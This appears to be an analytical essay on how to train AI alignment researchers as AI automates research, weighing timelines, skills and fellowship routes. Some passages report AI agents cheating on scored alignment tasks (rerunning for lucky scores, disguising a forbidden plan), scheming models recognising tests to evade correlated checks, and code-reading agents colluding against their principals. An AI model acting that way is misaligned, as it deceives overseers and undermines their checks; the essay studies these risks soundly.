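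Nine months is realistic for an experienced control researcher but not for a beginner. If Joanna needed two years to train and produce something useful in control, her work would have a 0.76 probability of arriving in time. The ratio without a slowdown would then be 2.4 instead of 2.0, because her control work could also arrive too late.

A slowdown matters much more if AI is close and the theory is nearly finished. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving each year and theorists need three more years, they finish in time with probability 0.125. A one-year slowdown raises that to 0.25, and a two-year slowdown raises it to 0.5. If AI never continues the theory, the two-year slowdown also raises the break-even ratio from about 1.1 to 2.5. So the people with the shortest timelines have the most to gain from a slowdown, provided they think the theory is a few years from success, which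 few theorists claim.

The type of slowdown also matters. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because people expect a pause to end automatically, whereas someone has to make the case for lifting a moratorium. He admits that chips could accumulate during a moratorium, allowing developers to move faster when it ends. If they made up half the lost time, a two-year halt would give theorists only one extra year. Political support is mixed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

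On the other hand, theorists might get more done in each year of a halt if they could use existing AI. If it doubled their pace for two years, they would do four years' work, and in the example with ten years' work their chance of success would rise to 44 per cent instead of 33. But a two-year halt that began in 2027 would be nearly over before anyone who started training that year became useful, so it would mostly help theorists who are already trained.

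## Which skills lose value as AI does more research

By the time a new researcher finishes training, AI will be doing some of the work they trained for. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that AI can most safely take over research whose results people can check. When people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on their judgments, notice when it cheats, and keep improving it.

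An AI's work is easiest to check when there is a number to improve, such as how often a model lies under pressure. Most experimental science has no single number, but scientists can settle many disputes with experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of recognising sound work. Conceptual research relies on argument alone. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people disagree for a very long time. He expects an AI's work to be hardest to judge in this kind of research.

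Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, then use a lot of that automated research to find better ways of judging arguments. For example, researchers could have two AIs debate thousands of questions with known answers, and measure how often a less expert judge picks the right side. The lessons might not carry over to questions without known answers, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this is an open problem.

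If he is right, AI could take over the proofs in foundational work early, because software can check them, while people would still have to judge whether the definitions fit a real AI. The skills of a mathematician who is best at proving what other people have stated may therefore lose value sooner than a philosopher's. Similarly, in control research it is easy to count how often a monitor catches a planted flaw, but it takes judgement to say whether a scheming model would plant flaws like those.

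### When people supply the score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault. In each attempt, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

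The rules barred agents from seeing the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising their own methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would use roughly $130 of model time in 6.4 hours. A researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

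Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and was partly luck. A second comparison is more worrying for anyone who hopes to make a career of their research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both sets did about equally well. When an attempt takes half an hour and a program scores it, making 150 attempts can substitute for knowing which one to try.

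People still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and those choices mattered. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

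In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The trial shows AI doing a lot of an Iterator's work, but not that it can nearly align a model by itself, because the audit covered only those ten faults.

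### When nobody supplies the score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and time on rented processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

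The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' decisions were much worse. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, compared this to proving a general claim from a few examples. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and both finished with more than half their money unspent.

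The agents also had plenty of warning. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers, and across about fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders later considered fatal but listed them among minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. An experienced researcher might have seen that one fault on the list made the rest irrelevant.

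Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two of the study's leaders acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a particular position on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. They published the reviews so that others could disagree. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when given one of the tasks, but companies have released better models since.

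The agents in both studies ran on Opus 4.8. They outperformed experienced researchers when people had defined success, but failed when they had to define it themselves. The studies differ in other ways too, but these results fit Carlsmith's argument well.

### How quickly mathematics caught up

David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who later graded the agent's paper on personas, tried in March 2026 to predict which research would be automated first. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds.

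| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | AI could do week-long experimental tasks by mid-2027 if recent trends held |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Defining deception well enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no big change for 18 months |
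| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to go |

He also tentatively estimated that automation of well-specified mathematics and theory would lag behind that of experimental work by 6 to 12 months. He had noticed that the best models solved about half of the easier problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and did about as well on a demanding software benchmark. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, where problems can take a mathematician weeks, the best model scored 37.5 per cent. Adding the lag to his first forecast would mean that well-specified theory is automated between March 2027 and March 2028.

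Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent on the hardest tier. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected many faulty problems in between. The two scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

Results on unsolved problems changed just as fast. In October 2025, OpenAI employees claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found solutions already in print, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten long-standing problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant,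 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Africa's lag therefore looks too long, at least for problems that somebody has already stated precisely. Theorists can't count on their mathematical skills keeping their value for an extra year.

The October release also showed how much work remains after an AI writes a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the others contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. According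 to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

Experts had trouble even reading some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician wrote that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lean wouldn't have helped him much. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and decide whether the result matters.

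An alignment theorist could soon be in the same position. Suppose an AI produces ten theorems a week about agents that rewrite themselves, all with valid proofs, and the theorist needs three days to work out whether each one applies to any system a company might build. She will fall behind in the first week, and proving another theorem herself would add little.

There is one sign that AI may also be learning to choose questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the release, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI has started doing work that Africa expected people to keep for longer. But posing a good question within mathematics is probably easier than turning a worry about deception into mathematics.

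### Mistakes that people are likely to miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could produce convincing but wrong evidence that the next model is safe, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of. People correct the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss. An AI can also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to check for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test", and the model being tested could infer from the name that it is in a test.

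Errors can also arise when someone combines results that are each correct. Suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. But suppose all three tests only work if the model can't recognise them, and there's a 5 per cent chance that it can. The chance that all three miss it is then at least 5 per cent. A company that multiplied the three numbers together would underestimate the risk by a factor of at least 50, even if each test report was accurate.

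Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make it worse because copies of one model share their training and can produce far more evidence than anyone can read. Later experiments would expose the error in most sciences, but in alignment the company might not learn about it until after deploying a dangerous model.

The ability to find the assumption that three reports share will probably be valuable for as long as people decide what to deploy. It requires both statistics and conceptual analysis, which few courses teach together.

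AI may eventually take over judging research too. AI reviewers rejected the agents' weak papers, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train research agents on such verdicts. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the outside reviewing tools had also recommended accepting early drafts. Until someone shows that AI reviewers can recognise excellent work as well, it's too early to say that human judges are no longer needed.

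### Will philosophical ability come by itself?

Wei Dai worries that AI will lag at philosophy, a concern he also discussed in an interview with Forethought. Part of his worry is that new technology could force people to make decisions before they or their AIs are wise enough to make them. For example, people might use AI to permanently lock in their current religion or ideology, partly to prove their loyalty to it. They could not reverse that later, whereas a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy.

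One reader replied to Dai that philosophical ability should come with general ability, because models learn from the existing philosophical literature and developers can have people grade the models' arguments. The reader added that if an AI were still bad at philosophy, people would notice and wouldn't trust it with important decisions, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics.

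Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. In 2025, Carlsmith already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most clever undergraduates. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve their models' conceptual thinking, because ordinary science depends on it. One of Carlsmith's critics gave the example of two published measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, one about ten times the other. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. Somebody has to suspect that one experiment measured something else, such as how quickly the chemical clears the gap between cells. A company that wants an AI to do biology will have to train it to question measurements in this way.

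The second part is weaker. People can tell when an AI gets a sum wrong, but they may not notice the persuasive but unsound arguments that Dai expects. The same critic of Carlsmith pointed out that a person can usually check whether an idea belongs in a paper if an AI names it as missing, but has nothing to check if the AI reports that nothing is missing.

So philosophers may become less valuable for producing arguments than for judging them. This assumes that they judge well. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly poor record of evaluating conceptual research, so philosophers' judgement may be unreliable even if it is scarce. Training more philosophers would help most if it also taught them to find out when their judgements were wrong, perhaps by having them assess old arguments that later evidence settled.

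### Why senior people gain more

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to AI research. If AI greatly speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts take up nearly all the time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for building and running experiments and 40 for choosing questions and judging results. If AI makes the experiments 100 times as fast, the project takes 40.6 days. The table shows how much more research the team can then do if it hires someone who halves the time spent on either part.

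| What the new person does twice as fast | Gain without AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running experiments | 43% | 0.7% |
| Choosing questions and judging results | 25% | 97% |

The team should hire the faster experimenter if it doesn't use AI, but with AI, good judgement is worth more than a hundred times as much as speed. Even if AI also halved the time that people spent choosing and judging, hiring the better judge would still raise output by 94 per cent. This would change only if AI could choose and judge well enough that the team no longer needed a person to do it.

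Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Senior engineers notice when an AI's code is badly designed and tell the AI what to change, while junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite the whole thing. These are employers' impressions, and the study did not measure the difference. But they help explain why employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and why many expected Connectors to gain value.

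The engineers who judge AI's code well learned to do it by writing code themselves, so practical skill keeps some value even when AI does most of the practical work. Similarly, someone who has never proved a theorem will have trouble seeing why a proof is pointless. People training for alignment research probably shouldn't skip coding, but they should expect employers to pay them for what it taught them to notice, and much less for the code itself.

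### Learning judgement when junior jobs disappear

People have usually developed research taste in junior jobs, by running other people's experiments and seeing which ones produced nothing useful. If AI runs those experiments, each employer saves money by hiring fewer junior researchers, but the field later has fewer senior ones. Beginners already make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires than they did in early 2025, though nobody has established that AI is the reason.

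Suppose employers would normally hire 100 juniors a year, of whom 20 would be able to lead research five years later. If they hire only 30 and the same proportion succeed, they will have six new leaders instead of 20. They will notice the shortage only after five years, when they can't fix it quickly. They could choose the 30 more carefully, but programmes have had little success in predicting who will do well.

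AI could also help people learn faster. With agents doing the engineering, a trainee might try 40 small research ideas in a year instead of four. Before each one, they could write down what they expect to find, why it would matter, and what result would make them stop. They would then have 40 chances to discover that they were wrong. But they may learn very little if they let the AI choose the ideas and interpret the results.

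This kind of practice teaches some parts of taste better than others. Joanna would soon find out whether her experiments tended to work, but she would learn more slowly whether they were worth doing, because 40 successful experiments can all be about something unimportant. To judge their importance, she would still need to argue with experienced people, who are as short of time as ever.

Joanna could practise her judgement on the AI's failures. Kirgis and colleagues released the human reviews of the agents' papers, along with detailed records for the question whose original paper is now public. She could read the agent's paper on that question, write down the flaw she considers fatal, and then compare her answer with the expert's review. One paper won't teach her much, but agents can easily produce more bad research. Expert reviews are harder to get, because reviewing a paper took days in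 this study.

Nobody knows how long human taste will stay ahead of AI's. Africa didn't expect AI to replace much of it before about September 2027, but he suspected that taste might be ordinary reasoning plus a lot of searching, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. He mentions one person who thought that by the end of 2026 people might have no better ideas than AI about what to study, which he calls highly speculative. The agents' poor decisions in the summer of 2026 count against such an early date, though AI's progress in mathematics showed how much can change in six months.

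If AI overtakes people in judgement before Joanna finishes training, it will probably have overtaken them in coding and proving theorems too, so she will lose little by having chosen judgement. If AI takes several more years to get there, people who can judge research will be among the most useful in the field. She should give more weight to the slower possibility, because that is where her choice makes a difference. She would still have to choose a subject to practise in, and the best one might be whichever gives her a mentor who regularly tells her that she is wrong.

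## Which training routes to expand

Experienced researchers who can tell a newcomer why an idea won't work are scarce, and every training route uses some of their time. A funder choosing between routes therefore has to consider how much of that time each one needs, as well as what kind of researcher it produces.

The times in this table are rough guesses, since hardly anyone has measured them.

| Route | People it draws on | Time to useful work | Demand on mentors | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
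|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More standard fellowships | Students, graduates and people changing career | Often under a year | High | Many alumni work in the field, but nobody has compared them with rejected applicants | Far more graduates than new jobs |
| Mentors and research managers | Present researchers and experienced managers | Months | Some at first, then they add supervision | Mostly participants' own estimates | Takes people away from research |
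| Experienced engineers | Consultancies and technology companies | Days to months, on a well-defined task | Low for each engineer, but someone must set the direction | One headcount estimate and eight work trials | AI can now do much of what the trials tested |
| Mathematicians and physicists | Mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | Months on a stated problem, years to find good ones | Fairly high, and few theorists can supervise | New programmes without published outcomes | The mathematics may not apply to real AI |
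| Conceptual researchers | Many fields, including philosophy | Probably years | Very high | Mostly the opinions of people MATS interviewed | Slow, and hard to select for |

### More standard fellowships

Fellowships are the easiest route to expand, because the programmes already exist and turn away most applicants. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing for 12 weeks. At that rate, another 100 places would cost $2.7 million before housing, offices and staff. If one fellow in ten became a researcher only because of the programme, each added researcher would cost at least $270,000. One in ten is at the top of the range that studies of BlueDot and AI Safety Camp suggest.

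In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reports that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. One reader guessed that about half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI's research ability. Another replied that the most capable newcomers already use AI to improve themselves. The first reader's worry seems most serious for beginners who would spend that year learning to run routine experiments.

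The same post gives results from a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 25 per cent named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, and 2 per cent named MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, and Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field. Even so, the results suggest that many people decide to work on AI safety well before they apply for a fellowship. A funder who wants to influence people's career choices may do better to fund something earlier, though more people would then be waiting for mentors.

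### Mentors and research managers

The grantmaker's main argument is that a researcher who spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to join the field for good almost doubles what she will achieve in her career. The grantmaker thinks many recent hires at places like Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help to lead a training organisation, and would do more good that way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood broadly agrees, but puts more emphasis on people who keep doing research and spend part of their time training others.

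The value of supervising fellows depends heavily on how long they can work before AI takes over. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of a year supervising four fellows, and one fellow in ten would not otherwise have become a researcher. That adds 0.4 researchers on average. If they are half as productive as the supervisor and work for five years, the field gains the equivalent of one year of the supervisor's work for the fifth of a year spent supervising. If they have only one year, the field gains a fifth of a year and breaks even.

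Willing mentors of a high enough standard have been hard to find. In winter 2024–25, MATS added fewer mentors and fellows than it had hoped, accepting only 77 fellows. Mentors who take part seem to like the program. A year earlier, they rated their likelihood of recommending it to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

A funder could pay a promising researcher to supervise two fellows alongside an experienced mentor, then to supervise alone in the next round. Math+AI @ Cornell, a university laboratory, would suit this because its groups of three to six people mix undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and professors, with one to three mentors in each. A postdoc could learn to supervise there while still getting advice. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether people who learn this way become good supervisors.

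Research managers can come from outside the field, so training them takes less away from research, and fellows report getting more done with their help. In autumn 2026, MATS opened a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. The track draws on some of the same people as the Generator Residency.

### Experienced engineers

Some of the engineers whom alignment researchers need may already work at consultancies that build machine-learning systems for other companies. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to count them in *How much technical talent is there?* They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They then used keywords and language models to look for employees whose LinkedIn profiles resembled those of technical machine-learning researchers. Their central estimate was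 1,121 people, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165. For comparison, McAleese counted about 600 technical people in the whole of AI safety.

These people make up only about one in 3,000 of the consultancies' employees, so they are hard to count. When Schons and colleagues tested their method on profiles that two people had rated by hand, it identified 79 per cent of the researchers and wrongly accepted 7 per cent of everyone else. Among 3.27 million employees, that error rate would produce roughly 240,000 false positives. Schons and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions about how common researchers are at consultancies. When they tried the method on Anthropic without the language-model ratings, it found nine researchers among 2,000 employees.

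Schons and colleagues also tested whether firms could do the work. They approached 97 firms, 20 applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each firm had to take a method for making a model forget selected data, extend it to remove the data in stages, and build the result into existing evaluation software. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and received a recommendation, two received a conditional recommendation, and three failed. The trials show that some firms can do this work well, but they don't confirm the headcount, because 57 of the 97 firms weren't among the 403.

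Two firms did the trial free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, one engineer would cost between $90,000 and $700,000.

The comparison with AI is already out of date. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30 and 40 per cent on the same task, so Schons and colleagues concluded that good consultancies could deliver work that AI couldn't. But by summer 2026, Opus 4.8 agents did nearly all the engineering in the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. Such agents might well pass a three-day task with clear instructions, for a few dollars an hour.

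Even very capable firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the results and take charge of the research direction. Hiring engineers this way therefore increases the demand for senior researchers, though one researcher could probably direct several engineers. A funder starting now should look for engineers who have kept large systems running and can tell when an AI's code is badly designed. The funder could test candidates by giving them plausible but faulty AI-written monitoring software and asking what they would refuse to release.

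### Mathematicians and physicists

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on AI safety. The paper is organized by mathematical field, so a probabilist or a geometer can turn straight to the relevant part. Each part ends with at least one open problem for people with no AI safety experience.

One of these problems comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

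Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they aren't. Let φ mean "both FairBots cooperate" and □φ mean "a proof of φ exists". The theorem is:

If a formal system proves □φ → φ, then it also proves φ.

The system can prove □φ → φ by examining the programs, because if there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate itself. The theorem then implies that the system proves φ, so the two FairBots cooperate.

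AI agents that could read one another's code might cooperate like this on useful work, or collude against the people they work for. But a real program can't search for a proof forever. Levine's open problem is to find how long the proofs in two FairBots' search must be allowed to get before the two cooperate. He suggests that a newcomer start by programming two such agents with a limit on proof length, then record the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

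A mathematician could start on that next week without much help from a mentor, but so could an AI. Since AI has become good at solving precisely stated problems, this route needs people who can state new problems precisely. In Levine's example, a tool for proving inequalities correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted, because its developers defined the task badly. Someone has to notice the difference and write a better definition.

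Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs programmes for people with this background. It planned for 150 to 200 people at its August 2026 conference in Berkeley. It also runs an introductory course, which usually lasts four weeks and includes about 130 hours of learning. Iliad says the course has more mathematics and less coding than ARENA. Its three-month fellowship is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields, though Iliad doesn't require a doctorate. The fellowship's recruiting is close to what Wentworth wants.

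In summer 2026, Iliad (2026) announced three more fellowships of 11 to 14 weeks, all starting before the end of the year. It gave short timelines as a reason to bring people in sooner, whereas critics of foundational work cite them as a reason to train fewer theorists. The fellowships overlap, so they will need mentors at the same time, and the field has only a few dozen theorists who could mentor. Introductory courses are easier to expand because one lecturer can teach a whole class.

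In *Announcing* (2026), a post about its autumn programmes, Iliad says it selects people by "estimated mathematical strength". A course full of mathematics needs people who are strong in it, but this criterion may favour those who are best at proving what others have stated. Iliad could also give applicants a vague worry about AI and see who can turn it into a useful definition. It doesn't seem to have published what its fellows went on to do, so outsiders can't yet tell whether its selection method works.

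### Conceptual researchers

According to yams and colleagues, potential Connectors develop by arguing regularly with a varied group of AI safety researchers. Those researchers have little time, and many work where outsiders can't easily enter. Trainees also produce little during training, so a funder may have to pay for a year or two with hardly any results to judge.

Suppose each trainee spends an hour a week with each of three experts. Over 48 weeks, each trainee would take up 144 hours of expert time, so 14 trainees would use about one expert's full working year. If a fifth of them became good Connectors after two years, the field would gain about three Connectors for two years of expert time. That would be well worth the time if each Connector could direct a team for ten years, but not if AI took over their work the following year. Experts could spend less time on training by meeting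 trainees in groups and having them criticise one another's ideas between meetings.

PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, comes closest to this route. It planned a winter programme of about three months in Cape Town, starting in November 2026. In the summer programme, fellows could also work with Vanessa Kosoy on her mathematical theory of agents, and exceptional fellows might be offered further paid research. PIBBSS says past fellows have gone on to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, but it doesn't say what proportion.

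Three months is a short time for this kind of training. One alternative is to set a smaller goal. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* describes a six-week programme for mathematicians and physicists that focuses on developing a research proposal. Another alternative is to give people a salaried job. PrincInt, the organisation behind PIBBSS, has advertised a postdoctoral position on the mathematics of interpretability at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

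Even when mentors want fellows to spend time thinking, fellows need visible results for their careers. One MATS mentor spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, wrote a few blog posts, and believes this encouraged deeper thinking later. The mentor has since chosen fellows who seem happy to do the same. But an applicant with no technical background found it very hard to get a mentor who offered this. A funder could help by guaranteeing a second year's salary before the first year's results are known.

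A test might help experts decide whom to spend their time on. When MATS was choosing fellows for its summer 2026 programme, 393 applicants for experimental projects took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* finds that mentors ranked 47 per cent of the top-scoring group and 12 per cent of the bottom group. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the test scores the ranked applicant higher 63 per cent of the time, which is about as good as MATS's main application score. The two scores were almost unrelated, so a programme could learn more by using both.

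This analysis is apparently machine-written, which raises doubts about it, and it shows only whom mentors chose, without tracking who went on to do good research. MATS also flagged 24 applicants for cheating with AI, and their average score was almost the same as the top group's. Either AI is already quite good at judging research directions, or the test measures something easier than taste. In either case, applicants should probably take the test under supervision.

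### What employers asked for

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested six changes to training programmes.

| Recommendation | Shortage it would relieve |
|---|---|
| Observe candidates for more than three months | Researchers whom employers trust to work without close supervision |
| Run four-week work trials | Employers' time to assess people they don't already know |
| Give each fellow a standard assessment by their mentor | References that employers trust |
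| Have fellows share a large codebase | Engineers who can work in a company's software |
| Place fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks | People who understand how policy is made |
| Teach forecasting, the economics of computing and rival views of the risks | Research taste, and perhaps eventually Connectors |

The interviewees told MATS that people often can't tell from a three-month project whether a researcher is independent or does well only under close supervision. Extensions can help, because an employer can learn a lot from how a fellow behaves when the mentor is less available. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for an extension, and mentors usually met with them less often during it.

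Four-week trials would produce less research but allow programmes to assess more people, four to five times as many according to the interviewees. Cutting a 12-week programme to four weeks would only triple the number, so each supervisor would also have to take more people at once to reach that figure. The consultancy trials suggest that even three days can show who can carry out a well-defined task, but not who can choose a good one. A programme could run four-week trials for 40 people and then offer ten of them six-month places.

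These changes would help employers find skilled people, but they wouldn't improve anyone's skills. They would ease the shortage of supervisors only if they led employers to people they would otherwise have missed and who need little supervision.

Standard assessments would help Joanna if she had done excellent work for a mentor but knew nobody at the company she wanted to join. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Mentors at MATS already rate fellows on technical skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression explains 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in those ratings. A new rating for "research taste" might just reflect the same impression. Asking mentors for an example would be more informative, such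 as a time when the fellow abandoned a bad idea before the mentor suggested dropping it.

Policy placements would do little for most technical fellows, but they would suit the communicators that Wei Dai wants. Explaining an obscure problem to a civil servant who has to make a decision within days would teach them things about communication that a seminar can't.

Strategy is hard to teach through seminars. According to yams and colleagues, MATS fellows valued seminars less when they were compulsory, and went to optional ones less as they became absorbed in their projects. MATS could instead teach strategy through fellows' projects, by asking each fellow to explain to a sceptic how their result would make AI safer, early enough to change the project if the explanation is poor.

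### Do newcomers lower standards?

MATS acknowledged in 2023 that rapid growth could dilute the field's judgement by bringing in too many people who are naive or who defer too much to others. If nobody leaves, people with less than two years' experience make up 32 per cent of a field that grows by 21 per cent a year, and 56 per cent of one that grows by 50 per cent. About twice as many people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026 as McAleese counted working full time, so fellows may already outnumber experts in online discussions and at some conferences.

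Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows have stayed level as the programme has grown, which is some evidence that the fellows' quality hasn't declined. But critics think the ratings increasingly reflect skill at machine learning, because more mentors look for it. One mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent MATS exhibition were fairly shallow. Kidd would bet that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years ago, which he considers a good thing. So technical standards have probably held up, but fellows may understand less about why their work matters.

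Kidd replies that strong Connectors now seem to be a smaller share of fellows, but there are probably more of them in total. Whether that is enough depends on how well people can pick out good work. If experts can easily find the ten best papers among 500, the other 490 do little harm. But if newcomers decide which papers get attention, or experts spend their days reviewing weak ones, those ten may have less influence than eight good papers among 50 would.

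Buck Shlegeris sees MATS and Redwood as following two different philosophies for producing more safety research, and thinks it's very unclear which works better. He adds that following a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have been a mistake, given how much research it has helped produce.

### Graduates who advance AI capabilities

Some people trained by alignment programmes go on to make AI more powerful. When MATS surveyed its early alumni, 1.4 per cent of those who replied were working on AI capabilities. Its later career data is much more worrying, with about one person working on capabilities for every eight working on safety. The survey probably understated the problem, since alumni who had left safety may have been less likely to reply.

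The usual reply is that one more person makes little difference to capabilities because so many people already work on them. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and the two areas matter equally, then by the w/n rule a newcomer to capabilities does a tenth as much harm as a newcomer to safety does good. Someone at MATS guessed that one new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, but thought ten was also a reasonable estimate.

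The margin is smaller if we count only people whose careers the programme changed. Suppose 80 alumni work on safety and ten on capabilities, but only 20 of the safety researchers and five of the capabilities researchers would be doing something else without the programme. The programme then does net harm if one capabilities researcher does more than four times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely for an ordinary engineer, but it could be true of someone who founds a leading AI company.

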